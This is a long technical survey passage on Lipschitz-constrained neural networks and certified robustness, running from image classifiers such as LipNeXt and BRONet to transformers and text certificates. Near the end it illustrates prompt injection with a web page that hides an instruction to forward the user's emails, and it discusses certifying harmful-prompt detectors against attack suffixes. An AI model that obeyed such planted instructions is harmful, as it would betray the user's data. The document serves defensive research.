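A feedforward image classifier does not have to remember earlier inputs, so limiting its Lipschitz constant to 1 causes no loss of memory, but it may reduce accuracy. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Certifying a 1-Lipschitz classifier's prediction at this radius requires its largest logit to exceed the second largest by more than √2·0.141 ≈ 0.20.

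### From the first generation to LipNeXt

Meunier and colleagues compared the first generation of these networks on CIFAR-10, averaging three training runs each. Certified accuracy was 61.4% with Cayley layers, 62.7% with skew orthogonal layers and 64.4% with convex potential layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, none reached 35%.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) moved on to larger photographs and 1,000 classes in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. The obstacle was the residual block x + g(x). The quick bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, which is too high whenever g partly cancels x. Their network, LiResNet, uses a simpler residual block with a tighter bound.

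Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built BRONet from matrices of the form I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Such a matrix reverses vectors in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. It is orthogonal for any V with linearly independent columns, and computing it does not require a truncated series.

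*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which rotates it slightly. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It has no convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel, which preserves length exactly. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

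| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 million | none | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convex potential | 236 million | none | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
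| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 1 million | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The LipNeXt results appear to be the best published for 1-Lipschitz networks as of October 2026. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than the BRONet trained with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks at larger radii, and at 108/255 the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% and BRONet 54.5%.

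### Comparison with other classifiers

With extra data, the largest LipNeXt has caught up on clean CIFAR-10 images with an older ordinary network, the ResNet in the NAIS-Net experiments, which scored 91.7%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt is still over 30 points behind the ordinary classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which has 88.6% accuracy. But ordinary classifiers have no useful certificate. The attack described earlier on the CIFAR-10 photograph needed a perturbation of only 0.07, half the customary radius.

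Randomised smoothing can certify an ordinary classifier without changing its weights. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote. If the noisy copies fall into the top class with probability p_A and into the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. As Brau and colleagues explain, this is a Lipschitz certificate too. Averaging over the noise makes each score Ψ⁻¹(p) Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, however erratic the original classifier is.

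The program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. The method also has a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass and has no sampling error.

LipNeXt's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed networks for which a formally verified certifier issued false certificates because of rounding. Someone who controls the weights can cause this on ordinary test images at standard radii. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with relative rounding errors of up to 0.4%. A strict certificate would therefore need the measured norms of its final matrices and an allowance for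 rounding.

Smoothing does better on ImageNet at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, a network evaluated with smoothing noise. HyCAS reached 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, while the best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached 30.6%. LipNeXt reached 22.4% at the smaller radius of 1, using a separate network trained for that radius.

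Other methods, such as AD-CERT from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), certify against image changes that stay within a limit for each pixel value. Adversarial training usually uses the same kind of limit but provides no certificate. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images.

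| Data | Allowed perturbation | Method | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8%, certified |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.75 | HyCAS | up to 85.4% | 44.3%, certified |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1%, certified |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8%, certified |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | Adversarial training | – | 74%, under attack |
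| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.5 | HyCAS | up to 72.3% | 32.7%, certified |

For perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, empirical robust accuracy is more than twice certified accuracy. Some of the gap may come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed, but much of it probably comes from the difficulty of training a network that a program can certify.

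### What drives the gains

Better layers explain little of the progress since the first generation. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same architecture and trained each version with the same loss and the same generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, up from 61.4% in their original network. The comparison is slightly unfair to some of the layers, because memory limits restricted the Cayley version to six backbone layers, while BRONet had twelve.

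The layers share the useful property of preserving the length of gradients, or nearly so. If each of 30 layers shrinks differences by 2%, the true Lipschitz constant is at most 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, but the certificate still uses 1, so the certified radius is little more than half of what it could be. Meunier and colleagues suspect that their convex potential layers lose certified accuracy in this way. Their smallest network and a ten-layer skew orthogonal network certified almost the same share of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, but the convex potential network was over 10 percentage points more accurate under a ten-step PGD attack of length 0.8.

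The training loss matters because ordinary cross-entropy does not set a target margin. A common remedy is to subtract an offset from the true class's score during training. For a target radius of 108/255 the offset is √2·0.42 ≈ 0.60, so the true class ranks first only if its original score exceeds every other by more than 0.60. Training for large radii lowers clean accuracy. The almost-orthogonal network, trained with such a loss, reached 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, still more than LipNeXt without generated data, but only 71.6% accuracy on clean images.

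Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability assigned to the true class after the offset. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, which leaves more capacity for difficult images. On ImageNet, this loss raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. Pooling that preserves length and the new orthogonal layers then each added half a percentage point.

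The theory behind the loss is weaker than these results. The proof shows that if a family of functions is small, its training loss cannot be far below its test error, but both could still be low. The bound on the size of the family is also too loose to be informative. For a margin scale of 1 and mid-grey CIFAR-10 images, the bound is about 28, although the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

Widening a network helps if there is enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, added only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set. *Orthogonium* reports that its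 orthogonal layers slow training by about 10% on ImageNet-scale data.

Four million generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%, the largest gain from any single change. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. Going from 50,000 images to four million is more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points at that rate. The actual gain was about eight, so either generated images help much less than real ones or the rate stops holding as the training set grows.

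Stability theory contributed ways to guarantee the Lipschitz constant, but most of the later gains in certified accuracy came from other sources, such as margin losses, greater width and generated images. Convex potential layers came directly from the differential-equation view, and the SDP-based and sandwich layers came from gain inequalities. Cayley and skew orthogonal layers correspond to steps of a skew-symmetric flow, but Meunier and colleagues pointed this out after others had proposed the layers. In the seven-layer comparison, SDP-based layers certified 76.8%, less than the 78.1% of ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constant.

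### Can a 1-Lipschitz network express enough?

One explanation for the remaining accuracy gap is that the constraint excludes functions a good classifier needs. The standard example is the absolute value |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz, but a stack of ReLU layers with weight matrices of norm at most 1 cannot compute it.

The slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so a network that computes |x| with layers of norm at most 1 cannot shrink a change in x at any layer. A ReLU unit that is switched off removes its share of the change, and later layers cannot restore it. Every unit that responds to x must therefore stay on for all x. The ReLUs then have no effect and the network is linear, so it cannot compute |x|.

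GroupSort solves this because it only reorders numbers, which preserves the length of gradients. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer takes the difference and divides it by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some features directly. Hu and colleagues show that doing this to half of the features can reproduce sorting in pairs.

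The limitation comes from combining ReLU with separate norm limits, not from ReLU alone. For example, a convex potential layer with W = −1 and b = 0 computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded set. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for GroupSort networks, but with weights constrained in the maximum norm. The case of several outputs is open.

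However, single-output functions are enough for a classifier. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if two classes are well separated, a suitable Lipschitz function classifies every image correctly and robustly. The same idea works for more classes. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and let the score for each class be minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. On an image of class y, the score for y is 0 and the others are at most −2r, so the margin is at least 2r. Each score is individually 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is half the margin, which is at least r.

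The "nearest image" in the theorem is the nearest of all images that could occur, including ones absent from the training set. So the theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples. For any number of training examples, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs problems in which a fully robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is provably impossible to learn from that many.

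In these problems, the sign of one small feature always indicates the label, but an attacker can easily flip it. The other features are large enough to withstand attack, and their signs together also determine the label. But 30 such features have about a billion combinations of signs, so a rule without any pattern cannot be learned from thousands of examples. Natural images surely have more pattern than that. Together with the gains from extra images, these results suggest, but do not prove, that the accuracy gap is mainly a problem of training and data.

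### What a radius of 36/255 covers

A Euclidean radius must be converted before it can be compared with a limit on each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the total change is at most √3072·ε ≈ 55.4ε. A certificate of radius 36/255 therefore covers all perturbations of up to 36/55.4 ≈ 0.65 brightness levels per value. The usual limit in attacks is 8 levels, which would require a radius of 1.74, about 12 times as large.

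The same radius covers a smaller change per value in larger images when the change is spread evenly. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 36/255 covers a change of only 0.09 levels per value, and a radius of 1 covers 0.66.

The Euclidean certificate also covers a change of 8 levels in 20 values, or of 36 levels in a single value, which exceeds a per-pixel limit of 8. It is therefore not a weaker version of the per-pixel certificate.

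The converted guarantee becomes competitive at a radius of 108/255, the largest that researchers usually report for CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at this radius, which covers 1.95 levels per value. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at 2 levels, but its clean accuracy is 79.2%, compared with LipNeXt's 92.7%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers have used the same conversion to turn smoothing's Euclidean guarantees into strong per-pixel ones.

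*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* limits the guarantee to perturbations within the certified ball, and many harmless changes to an image fall far outside it. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by a single level is a perturbation of length 0.217, which exceeds the certified radius of 0.141. Turning a 5 × 5 patch from black to white has length 8.7. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel moves every vertical edge. If one edge runs the full height of the image and the brightness jumps by half the range there, that edge alone contributes a length of 4.9, about 35 times the radius. Rotations, new camera angles and different weather change even more pixels.

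A certified network may still classify such images correctly, but only tests can show whether it does. Brau and colleagues point out that the argument behind the certificate works for any distance, Euclidean or not, as long as one can bound how much each layer stretches it. They cite a text classifier whose certificate counts edits to the input. A similar certificate for rotated images would need a distance that is small between an image and its slightly rotated copy, and layers that do not stretch that distance.

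## Transformers and large models

The leading language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, called its embedding. Its layers alternate between small feedforward networks, which process each token on its own, and self-attention, which combines information from different tokens. The methods described so far can limit the Lipschitz constant of the feedforward networks, but the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is harder to limit.

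### Why self-attention has no Lipschitz constant

A self-attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, (Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Kxⱼ)/√k, where Q and K are trained matrices with k rows. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average ΣⱼPᵢⱼVxⱼ, where V is a third trained matrix.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Three one-dimensional tokens, 0, c and −c, are enough to show why. Set all the matrices to 1, so that the weights for the first token are proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0 all the scores are zero, each weight is 1/3, and the first output is 0. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is the variance of the three tokens plus the first token's own weight:

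∂f₁/∂x₁ = 2c²/3 + 1/3 = (2c² + 1)/3.

This is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. With c = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to about 5.8.

The amplification in attention comes from multiplying tokens by one another. A change in x₁ changes the scores c times as fast, and the softmax then shifts weight between values that are a distance c from the average. Limiting the weight matrices therefore does not limit the amplification if the tokens can be arbitrarily large. Hu and colleagues, in their 2023 work on ImageNet, attribute the amplification to the softmax, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax alone at least halves every distance. Its measurements on attention scores from the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3 came close to that limit, at 0.4999 and 0.4995.

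The steep region is narrow. At x₁ = 0.5, with c = 10, the derivative is only about 0.75, because the token at 10 already has 99% of the weight. An average over typical inputs could easily miss such a region, but an attacker can search for it.

### What bounded inputs achieve

In practice, normalisation layers keep the tokens bounded. RMSNorm, a common one, rescales each token to length √d, where d is its dimension, and multiplies each component by a trained factor. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out that the inputs to self-attention therefore stay within a ball whose radius R depends only on those factors. Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a ball.

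The constant can still be large. If only token i changes, the shift in its attention weights can change its output at a rate of up to ‖V‖·‖QᵀK‖·R²/√k. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d = 768 and k = 64, so if the trained factors and both norms equal 1, this bound is 768/8 = 96. The bound for twelve such layers in a row would be about 10²⁴.

Longer texts make the bound worse. If all n tokens attend to the same token, changing that token changes all n outputs, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n times that of the change in one output. Castin and colleagues prove a bound that grows like √n. On real text in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4), which for 10,000 tokens is a factor of 10 instead of 100. But they also constructed inputs to the attention layer for which the growth was √n, so a worst-case certificate cannot use the smaller factor.

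*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs doesn't really restrict a language model, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The Lipschitz constant is then finite, but Kim and colleagues had already warned that a finite constant is of little use if its size is unknown.

Normalisation also amplifies differences between very small tokens, because it divides each token by its size or spread. Implementations usually add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the gain can still reach 1/√ε ≈ 316.

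Another approach bounds the range of the output instead of its slope. Attention computes an average, so the first output in the example above always stays between −10 and 10, however steeply it changes. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) starts from this fact and uses semidefinite constraints to derive tighter bounds for a given set of inputs.

### Repairs and their costs

Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product with a distance, making the weights proportional to

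exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√k).

Distant tokens then have almost no influence. For the tokens 0, c and −c, the sensitivity of the first output to the first token never exceeds about 1.65, whatever c is. The proof requires Q = K, and without that condition the layer again has no Lipschitz constant. In the maximum norm, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of tokens. With one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, it is 2.9 for three tokens and 18.7 for a thousand.

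They measured how much performance drops on a small task, predicting the next character of English text. The table shows the test loss (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1.061 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| Distance, with Q = K | 1.168 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance, divided by its Lipschitz bound | 1.246 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

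Distance-based attention needed more layers but trained stably with up to 18, while the ordinary version failed beyond 10. Even the version in the last row has no useful certificate, because adding the output of a 1-Lipschitz attention block to its input can double distances. Over 16 layers, this alone allows distances to grow by a factor of 65,536. According to the 2023 paper on *CertViT*, a method for image transformers, simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low.

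*LipsFormer* (2023) changes several components at once. It computes scores from the cosine of the angle between tokens, and its normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread. It also multiplies each residual branch by a small factor α. If there are N branches and α = 1/N, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most

(1 + κ/N)^N ≤ e^κ,

where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch. The bound no longer grows with depth, but it is exponential in κ. It is 148 for κ = 5 and about 10⁴³ for κ = 100, so the weights need limits too.

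Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extend the convex potential layer to attention. Their layer subtracts a weighted average of the other tokens instead of adding one:

x_next = x − ηΣⱼPⱼAyⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the tokens of the context, the weights Pⱼ are proportional to exp(xᵀAyⱼ), and the same matrix A has to serve for scores and values. The sum is the gradient of a convex function, whose second derivative is the variance that made ordinary attention steep. With the context held fixed, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x as long as η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ayⱼ‖². But if the vectors Ayⱼ have lengths up to 10, this limits η to 0.02, and attention can then move a token by at most 0.2.

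Furuya and colleagues prove that networks built from these layers can approximate any single-output function with the same Lipschitz properties on a bounded domain. The constant of 1 applies only to changes in the token being processed. Changes to the context, such as an attacker's edits to a document, also have a bounded effect, but the constant in that bound depends on the domain and the depth.

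Designers can leave attention out of image models. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with a 1-Lipschitz shift of features, similar to the one in LipNeXt. Selective state-space models also avoid attention, but their input-dependent coefficients multiply the state, which causes a problem similar to attention's.

### Training with an enforced bound

The most thorough experiments on language are by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed all normalisation layers and replaced each residual connection by the weighted average

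(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of layers. This connection is 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They divided attention scores by the dimension d instead of its square root, and rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1. (Their printed formula for a feedforward block seems to apply this rescaling twice, which would make the reported bounds slightly too low.)

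Newhouse and colleagues also limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. This works best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm. If each update adds at most η to the norm of a matrix and weight decay then removes a fraction λη of it, the norm cannot settle above 1/λ. They compared seven ways of limiting the norm. The best were spectral normalisation, which divides the whole matrix by its norm, and two forms of spectral capping, which reduce only the singular values above a chosen limit.

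On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with about two million parameters reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues concede that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text:

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
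|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Constrained, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A loss of 5.05 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound that is useless as a certificate.

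Most of the huge exponents come from attention. With weight norms of up to 8, the feedforward blocks together contribute a factor of at most e⁶³, or about 10²⁷. The bound for attention grows with the size of the activations, and the worst-case activations grow from layer to layer. The bounds are probably loose, and Newhouse and colleagues cite the small activations they measured as a sign of this. But small activations do not prove it, since the output in the three-token example stays between −10 and 10 while its slope reaches 67.

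As of October 2026, no larger language model trained under an enforced Lipschitz bound appears to have been published. Later researchers have limited the weights of much larger models, but their aim was to keep training stable.

### Keeping training stable

Training fails if signals or gradients grow out of control on the training data, but preventing this does not require a bound for every possible input. An ordinary residual connection passes the old state through unchanged, which gives signals a stable path through the network. Hyper-connections replace this path with several parallel streams, which each layer mixes using a trained matrix H.

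Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found in *mHC* that these mixtures became unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps, and the product of the mixing matrices amplified signals up to 3,000 times. A gain of 14% per layer is enough to produce this amplification over 61 layers.

The remedy is to make every H doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutations. Permutations preserve a vector's length, so their average cannot increase it, and the product of any number of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. The program obtains such a matrix by making all entries positive and then repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns. With four streams, the whole design increased training time by 6.7%.

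The constraint also limits what the mixing can do. With two streams and H = [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9], each layer multiplies the difference between the streams by 0.8, so after 30 layers only about 0.1% of the original difference remains unless the layers add new differences. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) criticises this loss of expressive power and adds that small errors in the rescaling can accumulate with depth.

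Other methods limit the trained weights directly. *Musec* (2026) reports that under Muon with a high learning rate, the norms of weight matrices in a medium-sized test model rose to between 300 and 400. MuonClip, which Moonshot AI developed for training models with a trillion parameters, restrained only the query and key matrices. By contrast, clipping the optimiser's updates kept all norms below 10. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes the norms of weights and updates in models with up to eight billion parameters, and reports bounded activations and better results than two standard optimisers. According to *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026), such constraints can take over the stabilising role of normalisation layers.

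These methods do not certify robustness. The doubly stochastic constraint applies to the mixing of streams but not to the attention inside each layer, and 24 matrices with norms just below 10 can amplify a signal by nearly 10²⁴. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. There seems to be no published Lipschitz certificate for any deployed large language model, though developers may have unpublished results.

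### Why distance between embeddings says little about text

Even a small Lipschitz constant would be hard to use for text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. If the certified radius around a text is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the certified ball contains no other text, so the certificate is true but rules out no attack.

A radius large enough to include another token is hard to reach. In the 10-Lipschitz model of Newhouse and colleagues, embeddings have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so two unrelated embeddings of full size are about 1.4 apart. The Lipschitz bound allows the output scores to change by up to 14 over that distance. But the scores have a root-mean-square size of at most about 8, so two outputs can differ by at most about 16 even without the Lipschitz bound.

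A small change to a prompt can also require a different answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tests language models on programming tasks in which changing one word, such as replacing "max" with "min", changes the program required. A model that gave the same answer to both prompts would be stable, but it would get at least one of them wrong.

Conversely, harmful inputs can be far from the original. Suppose that a user asks for a summary of a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's emails. The added sentences change the input's length, so its Euclidean distance from the original is undefined. Furuya and colleagues measure changes of context by the Wasserstein distance, which also covers insertions. It is the average distance that the tokens' total weight has to move to turn one context into the other. Ten new tokens among 990 old ones make up only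 1% of the weight, so the distance is small. A useful guarantee would need a small Lipschitz constant for this distance, but ordinary attention can give those ten tokens nearly all of its weight and so change the output greatly.

As with images, random changes to text are a poor guide to the worst case. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared random token substitutions with those chosen by HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. In all six models tested, with 5% or 30% of the tokens changed, HotFlip disturbed the output more than random substitutions at the same positions.

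### Certificates for token substitutions

A certificate for text can be stated in terms of the number of changed tokens instead of a distance. One form of randomised smoothing that provides such a certificate hides tokens at random and takes a majority vote over many partly hidden copies. If two texts of equal length differ in r tokens and the method hides each token independently with probability β, it hides all the differing tokens with probability βʳ. When it does, the model receives the same input for both texts, so the share of votes for any answer can differ between them by at most 1 − βʳ.

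For example, suppose a classifier labels prompts as harmful or harmless, with β = 0.9. If 80% of the votes are "harmful", that majority survives any r substitutions as long as 1 − 0.9ʳ is less than 0.3, which holds for r up to 3. But the classifier has to label each prompt from only a tenth of its tokens. With β = 0.5 or less, this argument cannot certify even one substitution.

Certification is easier when the attacker can only swap words for synonyms, because smoothing can then also replace words with synonyms instead of hiding them. Smoothing also treats the model as a black box, which matters because, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), some other certification methods are difficult to scale to large models.

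*CluCERT* (2025) applied smoothing with word substitutions to ChatGPT-3.5. The substitutes came from a synonym dictionary, words with similar embeddings and specialist word lists. The evaluation used 2,000 examples from each data set and 1,000 altered copies of each example. This type of certificate applies only to the model combined with the voting procedure, so it does not cover the ordinary chatbot, which answers each prompt directly. *S-GBT* (2026) also aims to certify robustness to word substitutions.

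Substitution certificates do not cover added text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 method for that case, which deletes tokens at random before a detector checks the prompt for harmful requests. If the deletions remove an attacker's suffix, the detector receives only parts of the original request. The method can certify against long suffixes, but its certified accuracy depends closely on how well the detector recognises harmful requests. The certificate also applies only to the detector's output and does not limit what a language model does in response to a hostile instruction on a web page.
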